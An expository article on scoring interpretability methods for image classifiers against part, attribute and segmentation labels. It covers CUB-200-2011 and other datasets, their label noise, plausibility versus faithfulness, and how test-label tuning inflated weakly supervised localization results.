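# Scoring interpretability methods with part, attribute and segmentation labels

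## The problem of scoring an explanation

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a class, such as a species of bird, and a confidence score. It computes the prediction from millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell the reason for the prediction by reading them. An explanation method is a procedure that identifies what in the image, or inside the model, led to the prediction. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. The field has no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, since there is usually no record of the true reason to compare it with.

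Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, give a photograph of a single bird to a network, which classifies it as "Cardinal" with a confidence of 0.76. They then compute a heat map that scores each image location by its contribution to the prediction. The high scores cover the whole bird, so the map doesn't show which part made the network choose "Cardinal" over the likely alternative, another bird called the Summer Tanager. A network that relied on the beak and one that relied on the plumage could both produce this map. The map would be a reasonable explanation if the alternative were a dog.

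The problem is common on bird photographs, where maps from the widely used method Grad-CAM tend to cover most of the bird and hardly change from one likely species to the next. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, had already traced it to framing, since heat maps work well when the object sits in a large background but much less well when it fills the picture. Biologists and radiologists work with such close-ups. Lay viewers also have trouble judging the maps. Most know roughly where the evidence for "bird" should be, but few know which details separate a Cardinal from a Summer Tanager, so they can't say what a good map would highlight.

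If the map had covered the sky instead, it would look wrong, but the viewer could not tell whether the model or the map was at fault. The network might really use the sky, in which case the map is a correct account of a bad model, or it might use the bird, in which case the map is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, point out that a sensible-looking map is just as ambiguous. The model and the method may both be sound, or a faulty method may have produced a sensible-looking map of a faulty model. A viewer who judges by looks draws the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations of sound or faulty model and sound or faulty method.

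Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Nauta and colleagues review, found that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no access to the classifier. When such a filter outlines a bird, the result can look like an explanation of why the classifier chose the label "bird". Even so, one in three of the papers in the review offered only hand-picked examples as evidence that their method worked.

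### The outputs that need scoring

Interpretability methods most commonly output heat maps. Many compute them from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if the activity at some location in the network changed slightly. Others use only the network's inputs and outputs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) repeatedly covers random portions of the image, records the class probability for each masked version, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. A pixel scores high if the probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. Keeping only the locations that score above a threshold turns either kind of map into a region.

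Here, a counterfactual explanation consists of regions that show why an image is class A and not class B. To find them, Wang and Vasconcelos multiply three maps location by location. In a photograph of a Cardinal, the product is large only where the evidence for "Cardinal" is strong, the evidence for "Summer Tanager" is weak, and the classifier's confidence is high. They then swap the two classes and repeat the process on a photograph of a Summer Tanager to find the matching region. For these two species, the regions fall mostly on the head. Wang and Vasconcelos later added the deliberative explanation, a list of regions that are ambiguous to the classifier, each with the two classes it confuses there. One example is the head of a Pelagic Cormorant, which resembles the heads of both the Brandt Cormorant and the Common Raven.

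Some models have explanations built in. A part-prototype network classifies an image by comparing its patches with example parts learned in training, so a score should measure whether each learned example consistently corresponds to a real part, such as a beak, across images. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, such as "bill shape: hooked", and then predicts the class from them, so the attributes need checking too. Researchers also name internal features of ordinary networks, for example calling a unit that responds strongly to wings the "wing" unit, and they need to check whether these names are accurate.

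In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language models whose terms are now used well beyond that field, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any other, even though the model passes through its built-in explanations by construction. However, some kinds of explanation have more tests available than others. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics in their review into 41 groups, of which 25 apply to heat maps and similar scores for input features. They found published use of only six groups for explanations in terms of concepts.

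### Three ways to score them

Researchers can score an explanation by testing it with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish experiments with experts at their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, from simpler experiments with lay people. In one of the simpler designs, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In another, they pick the better of two explanations. The expert experiments test directly whether an explanation serves its purpose. If it is meant to help doctors catch errors, an experiment in which they catch more errors is strong evidence that it works. But such experiments are difficult to repeat because the outcome depends on the interface and on who takes part, and this weakness has driven much of the work on labels. Wang and Vasconcelos judge the results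 to be "rarely replicable or even comparable".

The next option is to change the input, which requires no human judges. For the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues, a program removes pixels, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion score adds pixels to an empty or blurred canvas in the same order, and a large area is good. Both scores have the advantage of depending on the model's own behaviour rather than on anyone's opinion about where a network ought to look.

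The weakness of these tests is that an image with pixels removed is a new image. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch pasted onto a plain canvas, which a classifier may confidently call a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion, which reduces this problem, and constant values for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. These choices are sensible, but they affect the scores. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) varied the baseline image, which supplies the replacement pixels, and obtained different scores for the same kind of test. It recommends that nobody use the current methods in practice, which is a broad conclusion to draw from experiments on RISE and two orders of removal. The narrower finding still matters, because two teams that use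 different replacement pixels may not be able to compare their results.

That leaves comparison with human labels. A researcher takes a dataset that people have already labelled, decides which labels count as the right answer, and measures how well the explanation matches them. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) does this with lesions that experts marked on medical images, and finds that heat maps from Ablation CAM match the lesions far better than those from Eigen CAM. Wang and Vasconcelos use the part and attribute labels of CUB-200-2011 for birds, and the object masks of ADE20K for indoor and outdoor scenes. Comparison with a reference dataset is the most popular approach in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. It appears in 119 publications, of which 69 use human annotations and 50 use artificial data.

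Scoring against fixed labels requires no participants or replacement pixels, and a second team can download the same files. The weakness is that the labels record where people would look, which may not be what the network used. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognised the car by the road, a correct heat map highlights the road and exposes a flaw in the model, but it scores poorly on a benchmark with a box around the car. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the same example with a cat and grass.

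### What agreement with a label can mean

A weak label applies to the whole image and usually gives only its class. A strong label is more detailed and takes more work to produce. It can be the position of a part, an attribute, or a segmentation mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to an object or part. In the bird example, "Cardinal" is a weak label and a point on the beak is a strong one. The methods of Wang and Vasconcelos need part or attribute labels only to evaluate an explanation, not to produce it, so the classifier can be trained on class names alone.

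A benchmark's ground truth is the set of regions or concepts it counts as correct. The term is too strong, because a person chose the rule that turned labels into right answers. Matching the ground truth is a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for explanation quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" more broadly, for any formal stand-in that needs no human experiment, and think stand-ins are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. It is easy to measure how well a method locates a bird's beak, but we need separate evidence that methods that do this well also explain well.

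The main distinction in scoring an explanation is between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider relevant, and faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much the two can differ with an imaginary text classifier, whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the answers explained by punctuation, and their decisions improve. Yet every explanation is unfaithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier made its prediction.

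They conclude that human-provided labels should not be used to test faithfulness, partly because an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions too. If a network mistakes a Summer Tanager for a Cardinal, a faithful map shows whatever misled it, which no annotator marked in advance. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly hold that human annotations test plausibility, while artificial images can test faithfulness if their makers built in exactly one valid reason for the class. They note that comparison with labels assumes that a model which predicts correctly does so for the intended reason. One remedy in their review is to score only images that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. This excludes the misidentified tanager but can still include correct predictions made for an unintended reason, such as a car that the network recognised by the road.

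The objection is right that label agreement alone can't prove an explanation faithful, but agreement may still carry some information. A network that reliably separates two nearly identical species must be using something that differs between their photographs. If the birds differ only at the head, a map that highlights the head could be correct, though the backgrounds may also differ if the species live in different places. Researchers also have no settled alternative to label agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

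Reproducibility is a separate, more modest goal. A score is reproducible if another team gets the same score using the same data and procedure. Fixed labels help with this, but every team that runs a benchmark can still get the same misleading ranking.

### Precision, recall and IoU

Researchers regularly use the same three measures to compare explanations with strong labels. Suppose people have marked 15 points on the bird, one for each part, and a benchmark counts four parts as separating the two species: beak, crown, forehead and throat. (These four are only for illustration.) An explanation highlights a region that contains five of the marked points: beak, crown, forehead, nape and breast.

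Precision is the share of selected parts that are correct. Three of the five are, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6.

Recall is the share of the correct parts that the explanation selects. This explanation selects three of the four, all but the throat, so recall is 0.75.

The heat map over the whole bird shows why both precision and recall are needed. It contains all 15 points, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 4/15, about 0.27. Raising the threshold shrinks the region, which often improves precision but lowers recall. Wang and Vasconcelos therefore vary the threshold and plot precision against recall as a curve.

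Points have no area, so measuring overlap requires mask labels. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by their combined area. If the mask of a bird's beak contains 400 pixels and the highlighted region contains 600, with 300 in common, the combined area is 400 + 600 − 300 = 700 pixels and the IoU is 300/700, or about 0.43. Identical regions score 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0. A highlighted region of 10,000 pixels that covers the whole bird, including the entire beak, scores 400/10,000, or 0.04.

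Precision and IoU are easy to compute, but they require detailed labels, such as marked beaks, which someone has to pay for and which the methods being tested can often do without. It is therefore fair to ask what these labels provide that class names could not. It is also unclear what a high score shows about the network, beyond the method's highlighted regions being where people expected them.

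## Choosing a dataset: what the labels record and how reliable they are

A heat map that covers a whole bird is too vague to explain why a network chose one species over another, but a dataset with only class names can't be used to penalize that vagueness. Doing so requires part labels and fine-grained classes, which share the same parts and differ in only a few of them.

Bird species are an extreme case. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that all birds have the same basic parts, yet even experts can hardly tell some pairs of species apart, including many sparrows. Since every species has a beak, the presence of a beak doesn't help identify the species, though its shape may. An early experiment by Wah and colleagues suggests that much of the useful evidence is tied to parts. Their simple classifier named the right species for 17.3% of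 images when it was given the true part positions, and for 10.3% when it had to find the parts itself. Both figures are very low by later standards but well above the 0.5% expected by chance.

### What CUB-200-2011 records

CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 60 images for most of them. The photographs come from searches for each species on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the search results and supplied the detailed labels. The standard split has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images.

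Five workers per image marked the position of each of 15 parts, or recorded that it was not visible. The parts are the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, plus the left and right eye, leg and wing. The official position of a part is the median of the five workers' positions, so one stray click has little effect. If the workers place a beak at horizontal positions 200, 202, 203, 205 and 260, the median is 203, while the average would be 214. Labelling all 11,788 images took 15 × 5 × 11,788 = 884,100 judgements.

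The README of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* lists a file with every worker's clicks, so other teams can see how much people disagreed about a part. Wah and colleagues used this spread as a unit of error. An average worker is off by one standard deviation of the clicks for that part, and their automatic part detector was off by 2.47 standard deviations. The same unit would be useful for scoring explanations, because a region closer to the official beak point than a typical worker's click has not really missed the beak.

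The attribute labels come from a vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, which the makers based on an online tool for identifying birds. The group for belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, which makes them valuable for scoring explanations. If two species differ in belly colour, the labels show both the difference and where to look for it. Wah and colleagues noted that most attribute datasets of the time did not include locations.

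Workers also recorded how sure they were of each attribute. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) lists the four codes as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". A program that ignores the codes and reads only whether an attribute is present can count a belly hidden behind a branch as not red. A separate file gives the percentage of the time that people judged each attribute present in each species.

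### How far to trust the bird labels

Wah and colleagues warned that part and attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than class names, but the class names have errors too. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) had experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology check the entire dataset. The experts found 494 images labelled with the wrong species. Of these, 252 showed a bird from outside the dataset's 200 species, and 242 showed a different one of the 200. The paper's stated error rate is about 4.4%, although 494 of 11,788 is 4.2%.

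*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) introduced CUB++, a corrected version of CUB that leaves out 252 images (119 training and 133 test) whose true species is not in the dataset.

An error rate of 4% does little harm in training. Van Horn and colleagues found that when 5 to 15% of the training labels were wrong, the error on a clean test set rose by only about one percentage point. Wrong labels in the test set distorted the measurement much more, and explanation scores come from test images. If a photograph of a Cardinal is labeled "Summer Tanager", a benchmark may count the wrong parts as correct and give a good explanation map a lower score. The corrected test labels are the better choice unless a team needs to compare its scores with older ones.

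The filtering also biased the dataset in a way that relabelling can't fix. Van Horn and colleagues had experts label the raw Flickr results and found that workers had discarded, on average, 11.6% of the correct images of each species. Workers tended to discard the most difficult photographs, so a score on CUB-200-2011 measures how well an explanation method works on relatively clear views.

Part positions are probably the most reliable of the detailed labels, because clicking on a tail requires no knowledge of birds. In the same study, paid workers located parts as accurately as volunteer bird enthusiasts did, and somewhat faster. But one skilled birder named species more accurately than ten workers combined.

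Attributes require more judgement, and each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a belly that some workers call red and others rufous (reddish brown). *Make an Omelette with Breaking Eggs* (2021) shows two similar-looking photographs of one species with quite different attribute labels. It relabels the images with automatic attribute detectors, which average out some of the workers' inconsistency by learning from many images. The new labels may help in training, but they are a doubtful basis for a benchmark because the detectors learned from the same noisy labels and can share the errors of the networks under test.

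*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measured the inconsistency by comparing the labels on individual images with those for the species. The two agree about 82–84% of the time, regardless of how certain the workers are required to be. Requiring the highest level of certainty discards about 45% of the labels, with almost no gain in agreement. Agreement is lowest for attributes that are hard to see, such as details of shape or of the tail, and higher for overall colour and size.

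Worker error explains only part of the remaining 16–18%. Male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head and females don't, so a worker who labels a female correctly can still disagree with the species label. But high agreement is also easy to reach when most answers are "no". A worker who picks one option in each of the 28 groups marks 284 of the 312 attributes absent, and two careless workers would agree on most of those. This makes 82% agreement hard to interpret. Many teams replace the image labels with a majority vote for each species, which removes the workers' mistakes but also gives male and female woodpeckers the same head labels.

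Some test images also appear in ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which researchers usually train a network before adapting it to birds, so a network may already have been trained on them. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) reports that 22 of the 5,794 test images are in ImageNet's training set, and that its bird classifier scores 84.0% without them. In *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, guopei compared digital fingerprints of the files and found 23 identical pairs.

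*A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026), however, found only two CUB images in ImageNet-21K, which includes most of ImageNet-1K, and neither was in the paper's own test split. The counts conflict, possibly because an image's fingerprint no longer matches after resizing. Even the highest count is 0.4% of the test set, too little to change an average score noticeably, and a team can drop the listed images.

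### One point per part, six of them in the head

Even perfectly accurate part labels would leave some explanations hard to score. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes how a team at Oregon State University met this problem with a method that condenses a classifier's internal activity into a few features. The team wanted each feature to correspond to a small area of the bird, so they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's heat map was spread over the 15 parts. A feature spread evenly over *n* parts has an entropy of ln *n*, so raising *e* to the entropy gives an effective number of parts. The average was *e*^1.96, or about seven parts, which reviewers thought was far too many.

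The team attributed the result partly to the labels. Six of the 15 points lie in the head, a very small region, so a smooth heat map centred on one of them easily spreads to the others.

Suppose the crown is the only part that separates two species. A small patch of heat on the crown may also cover the points for the forehead, the beak and the visible eye, which gives a precision of 1/4. If the tail were the distinguishing part, a patch of the same size would cover only the tail point, for a precision of 1. The two maps are equally sharp, and their scores differ only because of where the dataset's makers put the points. Crowded points can also inflate a map's score, because when several head parts count as correct, one crude patch over the head covers them all.

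Marking each part with a single point is also a problem for large parts. A region can cover most of a wing but miss the point at its centre, or include the point but little of the wing around it. Precision and recall based on these points don't measure how much of the wing the region covers.

Masks solve this problem, but annotators have to draw them. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, needed part regions for CUB-200-2011 and annotated a random 15% of each species' images, roughly 1,800 photographs. For birds, they used broad labels such as head, wings, tail and beak.

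They then transferred part labels automatically from annotated images to similar unlabelled ones. They tested the transfer on PartImageNet, which has part masks for about 24,000 images in 158 ImageNet classes. On average, 84.28% of the transferred labels were right. That is impressive for so little manual work, but about one label in six was wrong, which is too many for a test set.

### Scenes, and labels at several levels

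ADE20K's labels are masks, so they avoid the limits of points. The dataset contains indoor and outdoor photographs in more than 1,000 scene categories, with a benchmark set of masks for 150 kinds of object. It is also part of Broden, a pooled dataset for scoring a network's internal features. Wang and Vasconcelos treat each scene as the class and the objects in it as its parts, so a bed is part of a bedroom roughly as a beak is part of a bird. IoU can then measure how closely the region given by an explanation of "bedroom" matches the bed.

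These labels are less detailed than the bird labels. When they are used this way, each object has only one attribute, the share of a scene's photographs in which it appears. The labels can therefore show that beds are typical of bedrooms, but not that a particular shape of bed is typical of hotels.

Each category also has only about 16 images, so a single photograph can shift the estimated frequency of an object by about six percentage points. The classifiers that Wang and Vasconcelos trained were right less than 60% of the time on average, so many of the explanations on ADE20K are of mistaken predictions. For these, the labels of the true scene are a poor guide to what the network used.

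Mask labels can be inconsistent because objects can be named at several levels of detail. The Oregon State team ran into this problem with Places-365, another scene dataset. When an explanation focused on a bed, the label at that spot could be "bed", "blanket", "comforter", "cushion", "pillow" or "sheet", so a feature that responded only to beds appeared to respond to six different things.

IoU can drop sharply when objects with their own masks cover part of another object. Suppose a bed occupies 10,000 pixels, including 7,000 covered by a blanket and pillows that have separate masks. The "bed" mask then has only 3,000 pixels, so an explanation that outlines the whole bed perfectly gets an IoU of 0.3.

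The same mismatch can occur in ADE20K wherever one labelled object lies on top of another. The Oregon State team would like a dataset with complete part masks arranged in a hierarchy, so that evaluators could choose the level that suits the explanation. Until one exists, evaluators can merge the affected labels before scoring, provided they choose the merges before seeing any results and publish the list.

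### Other photographic datasets

Most alternatives to CUB-200-2011 have good labels of one kind but lack another. NABirds, which Van Horn and colleagues built with the help of bird enthusiasts, has 48,562 images and 11 part points per bird. Experts curated the images and split species into separate classes where sex, age or plumage changes the bird's appearance. NABirds lacks CUB's attribute labels, so it can be used to check whether an explanation found the wing, but not whether the wing separates two species.

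Pascal-Part has part masks for everyday objects, but the Oregon State team found its parts too coarse for their features. PartImageNet has many more classes, though they include objects as different as airliners, minibuses and hounds, and a map that highlights the whole object may reasonably explain why a model classifies an image as an airliner rather than a dog. PartImageNet also uses ImageNet's photographs, whose class labels are sometimes wrong. One of its classes is "kite", the bird of prey, and Van Horn and colleagues found that 260 of ImageNet's 1,294 images for that class were wrong.

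CelebA labels photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators independently labelled 1,000 images, and for some attributes they agreed on 85% of the images or fewer. Even "wearing hat" produced 14 disagreements, mostly over whether a scarf or visor counts. Written definitions would settle many such cases, but face-attribute researchers have mostly relied on informal ones.

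In *Attention Lattice Adapter*, Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025) report that ImageNet-S has 1,195,741 images in 919 classes, and that 21,609 of the images have masks of whole objects. They also use whole-bird masks for CUB-200-2011, where their explanation method improves the average IoU by 53.2 points over the baselines. This is good evidence that their maps outline birds well. But whole-bird masks remove the main advantage of using a bird dataset, because the map of the whole Cardinal, which was too vague to explain the choice of species, would score close to 1 against such a mask, while a precise map of the beak would score close to 0.

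| Dataset | Detailed labels and size | What it can score | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 15 part points and 312 attributes on 11,788 images; 200 species | Heat maps, counterfactual regions, part prototypes, attribute predictions | Crowded head points; noisy attributes |
| CUB part masks (Rathore and Tadepalli) | Part masks on 15% of the CUB images | Regions and part-based explanations, by overlap | Small; broad parts |
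| NABirds | 11 part points on 48,562 images; 555 classes | Whether a region or prototype finds a part | No attributes to identify the distinguishing part |
| ADE20K | Masks for 150 kinds of object; over 1,000 scene categories | Regions in scenes; internal features named after objects | About 16 images per category; overlapping names |
| PartImageNet | Part masks on about 24,000 images; 158 classes | Heat maps and part prototypes, by overlap | Many classes differ in more than a few parts |
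| Pascal-Part | Part masks for everyday objects | Heat maps and internal features, by overlap | Coarse parts |
| CelebA | 40 attributes per face | Attribute predictions | Attributes carry no location; loose definitions |
| ImageNet-S | Object masks on 21,609 images; 919 classes | Whether a heat map falls on the object | Cannot tell one part from another |

### Which labels each question needs

A sensible rule is to use the cheapest labels that would give good and bad explanations different scores. Object masks, such as those in ImageNet-S, are enough to test whether a heat map falls on the object or the background, so paying for part labels would be a waste. The masks in ADE20K are suitable for testing which objects support a scene prediction, once the evaluator has decided which object names to merge.

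Part points are enough to identify which part of an object a map or a learned prototype picks out if the parts are far apart, such as a wing and a tail. Distinguishing adjacent parts, such as a crown and a forehead, requires part masks, as does any claim about how exactly a region fits a part.

Location labels alone are not enough to score a counterfactual explanation. Scoring an answer to "why a Cardinal and not a Summer Tanager?" requires attributes tied to parts, which show where the two species differ. Of the datasets in the table, only CUB-200-2011 has these on a large scale, which largely explains why researchers keep using it despite the noise. Species-level labels are usually good enough here, because the question is about species.

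Checking a model that predicts attributes requires labels for each image. If the model predicts a red belly, the evaluator needs to know whether the belly in this photograph is visible and red, which can't be determined from a majority vote over sixty other photographs. For such a benchmark, it would be worth paying several people to relabel a smaller set of test images using written definitions.

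## Which labels may be used for training, tuning and testing

CUB-200-2011 has part and attribute labels on both its training and test images, so a team must decide how much of that information its explanation method may use. In the published NeurIPS reviews of Wang and Vasconcelos's *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), one reviewer praised the experiments but objected that the method "needs to be trained on datasets that have strong annotation of feature". Most classification datasets have no such labels.

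In *Deliberative Explanations*, Wang and Vasconcelos argue that training requires only class labels and that strong labels are used only in the test set, so evaluators need them but practitioners do not. They also defend using labels for scoring because it is easier to replicate than experiments with people.

The reviewer was wrong about training. The classifier and the extra network that estimates how hard each image is to classify both learn from species names. The method then produces an explanation by combining heat maps for two classes with a heat map for difficulty. No step uses part or attribute labels, such as beak points or bill shapes.

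But the reply doesn't fully address the problem practitioners face. A hospital with X-rays labelled only by diagnosis can produce deliberative explanations for them, but it can't score those explanations. It has to assume that a method that did well on bird images also does well on lung X-rays.

Wang and Vasconcelos also used the test labels for some tuning. They compared three difficulty scores, several ways of computing heat maps and three networks on the labelled test images, then used the best difficulty score in the remaining experiments. This probably did little harm, because there were few candidates and the gap was large. On ADE20K, the best difficulty score had an average IoU of 23.8%, against 21.8% for the runner-up, and repeated runs differed by only about 0.2 points. They also reported results for regions covering from 1% to 90% of the image, instead of picking the best threshold.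 However, the results come from the 100 most difficult test images in each dataset, and repeated runs on those images don't measure how much the results would change with another hundred.

### What each use of the labels allows

| Strong labels used for | What a high score can show | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | Class labels are enough to produce regions that match the parts | Labels on the test images; no labelled examples to guide the choice of settings |
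| Tuning and testing | The method can match the parts once someone has chosen its settings with labelled examples | A second labelled set, separate from the test images; users in a new field may need one too |
| Training, tuning and testing | A model can learn to reproduce the labels on new images | Labels on many training images in every new field |

Testing only is the cheapest option, though not cheap. The test images of CUB-200-2011 alone account for 434,550 of the dataset's 884,100 part judgements.

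The more a method learns from the labels, the less its agreement with them reveals about the classifier. A network trained to highlight beaks will highlight them on new birds whether or not the classifier uses beaks. Concept bottleneck models have to learn from attribute labels, so a high attribute score shows that their training worked.

Tuning is the hardest use of labels to detect, because it leaves no trace in the finished method. A paper can truthfully state that its network was trained only on class labels, even if someone used hundreds of labelled boxes to choose the learning rate.

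### How location labels leaked into localization research

The best-documented case comes from weakly supervised object localization, the task of finding an object with a model that has learned only from class labels. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), from the same family as Grad-CAM. The network divides the image into a grid of *H* × *W* locations, computes a score *f*<sub>c</sub>(*i*, *j*) for class *c* at each one, and averages them to get the class score:

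*h*<sub>c</sub> = (1/*HW*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *f*<sub>c</sub>(*i*, *j*)

CAM displays the local scores as a heat map before they are averaged. To turn the heat map into a box, a program rescales the scores, keeps the locations above a threshold and draws the tightest box around the largest connected area. The box usually counts as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5.

CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, so later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object. Hide-and-Seek removes random patches from the training images. The attention-based dropout layer (ADL) suppresses the highest-scoring regions inside the network during training. Published results seemed to improve quickly. The share of CUB images for which both the predicted species and box were correct rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3%.

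*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most of this progress was illusory. Part of the problem was that methods set their thresholds in different ways. CAM kept locations that scored at least 20% of the maximum, while CutMix, a later method, used 15% and rescaled the map differently. Hide-and-Seek chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", and others searched over a range of values.

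This can create a false improvement. Suppose one method's map gives a bird's head a score of 1, its body 0.15 and the background 0.05, while another method's map gives them 1, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, only the second map yields a box around the whole bird. The first map yields the same box at a threshold of 0.1. Both maps separate the bird from the background equally well, but a fixed threshold of 0.2 makes the second method look much better.

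The other leak came through hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the patches to hide. The newer methods added several of these. Choe and colleagues point to published tables that compare settings for Hide-and-Seek, ADL and ACoL directly on the test set. Each comparison gives the method some information from the test boxes, and nobody had fixed how much a method could receive.

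Class labels alone may not determine where an object is, so Choe and colleagues don't attribute the leaks to carelessness alone. In photographs of ducks, water is often more common than visible feet. Suppose 70% of patches showing water come from duck photographs, but only 50% of patches showing feet do. Even a model that estimates these probabilities exactly will score water above feet, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background. Adding photographs of water without ducks would help, but otherwise someone has to supply information about location.

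Tuning an explanation method on location labels can make its explanations worse. If the classifier relies on the water to recognise a duck, like the one that recognised a car by the road, tuning the map until it covers only the duck would improve the localization score but hide the classifier's reliance on the water.

### A fixed allowance of labels

Choe and colleagues gave every method the same labelled examples. They divided each dataset into training images with class labels only, a smaller tuning set with boxes or masks, and a test set used only for the final result. CUB-200-2011 had no spare images for tuning, so they collected 1,000 new ones, five per species.

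They searched Flickr for each species, removed duplicates of CUB images, and kept only photographs that three people all agreed showed the right species. To keep the new set similar to CUB, they then removed images for which a classifier trained on CUB had confidence below 0.5 in the right species. This step also removes hard cases, so the tuning set is probably of little use for measuring how a method handles them. Finally, they drew a box around each bird.

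For every combination of method, network and dataset, they tried 30 random settings, chose the one that scored best on the tuning set and ran it on the test set. They scored each method at its own best threshold so that no method would benefit from a fixed threshold that happened to suit it. The experiments took about 9,000 GPU hours.

The improvements over CAM almost disappeared. Averaged over three networks and three datasets, CAM scored 63.8%. Hide-and-Seek, the best of the five later methods, scored only 0.2 points higher, and three of the five scored lower than CAM. On CUB, CAM's boxes were correct for 68.8% of images and ADL's for 70.8%. An unlearned heatmap, with a blob fixed at the centre of every image, reached 59.7% because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle.

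Choe and colleagues then used the tuning labels, 1,000 bird boxes, to train a network directly to separate bird from background. This few-shot baseline, which learns from only a few labelled examples per class, was correct on 92.0% of the CUB test images. One or two labelled photographs per species were enough to beat CAM. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, at 66.3% against 63.8% for the best weakly supervised results, and the baseline needed eight to ten labelled images per class to overtake CAM. Birds are an easy case because they all look roughly alike, so one example per species gives the network 200 examples of a bird.

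This comparison was flawed because the few-shot baseline also has settings to choose, and no labelled images were left over for choosing them. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, a longer journal version, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) chose these settings on a fifth of the tuning set. They also scored the bird images against masks instead of boxes, so the new numbers aren't comparable with the old ones. The few-shot baseline still led on CUB, scoring 85.0 to CAM's 70.8, although ADL narrowly beat the baseline on one of the three networks. No later method beat CAM on the overall average.

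A few strong labels help localization more in training than in tuning, but this doesn't carry over directly to explanation. The few-shot network has no connection to the species classifier, so its map can't explain why that classifier predicted "Cardinal". Yet it would easily get the top score on a benchmark that rewards covering the bird. A good explanation benchmark should include such a baseline, because if a model with no connection to the classifier scores highest, the score measures how well a map finds objects.

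Choe and colleagues also used the same test to score common explanation methods on OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs. CAM scored 60.5 and plain gradients 54.8. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients over progressively darkened copies of the image, scored 57.5. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, scored 44.4, below the central blob's 46.7. The comparison may favour CAM, since all the methods were applied to classifiers whose settings had been chosen to suit it.

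### What later work changed

The finding that nothing beats CAM is now out of date. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods published between 2016 and 2023. With human-drawn boxes used for tuning, CAM's boxes were correct for 70.4% of CUB images, while three newer methods, TS-CAM, SCM and SAT, scored between 90% and 92%, close to the few-shot result of 2020. But the newer methods ran on a transformer and CAM ran on an older type of network, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the methods themselves.

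The labels used for tuning can greatly affect localization scores. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the CAM model by species classification accuracy, which requires no bounding boxes, its localization score on CUB fell from 70.4% to 29.4%. Localization typically peaked early in training and then declined while species accuracy kept rising, so the model that classified best localized poorly. Choosing the threshold on the tuning set instead of the test set lowered CAM's score by only 1.2 points.

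Choe and colleagues consider the early peak to be noise and recommend scoring the final version of the network, while Murtaza and colleagues treat the peak as something good tuning should find.

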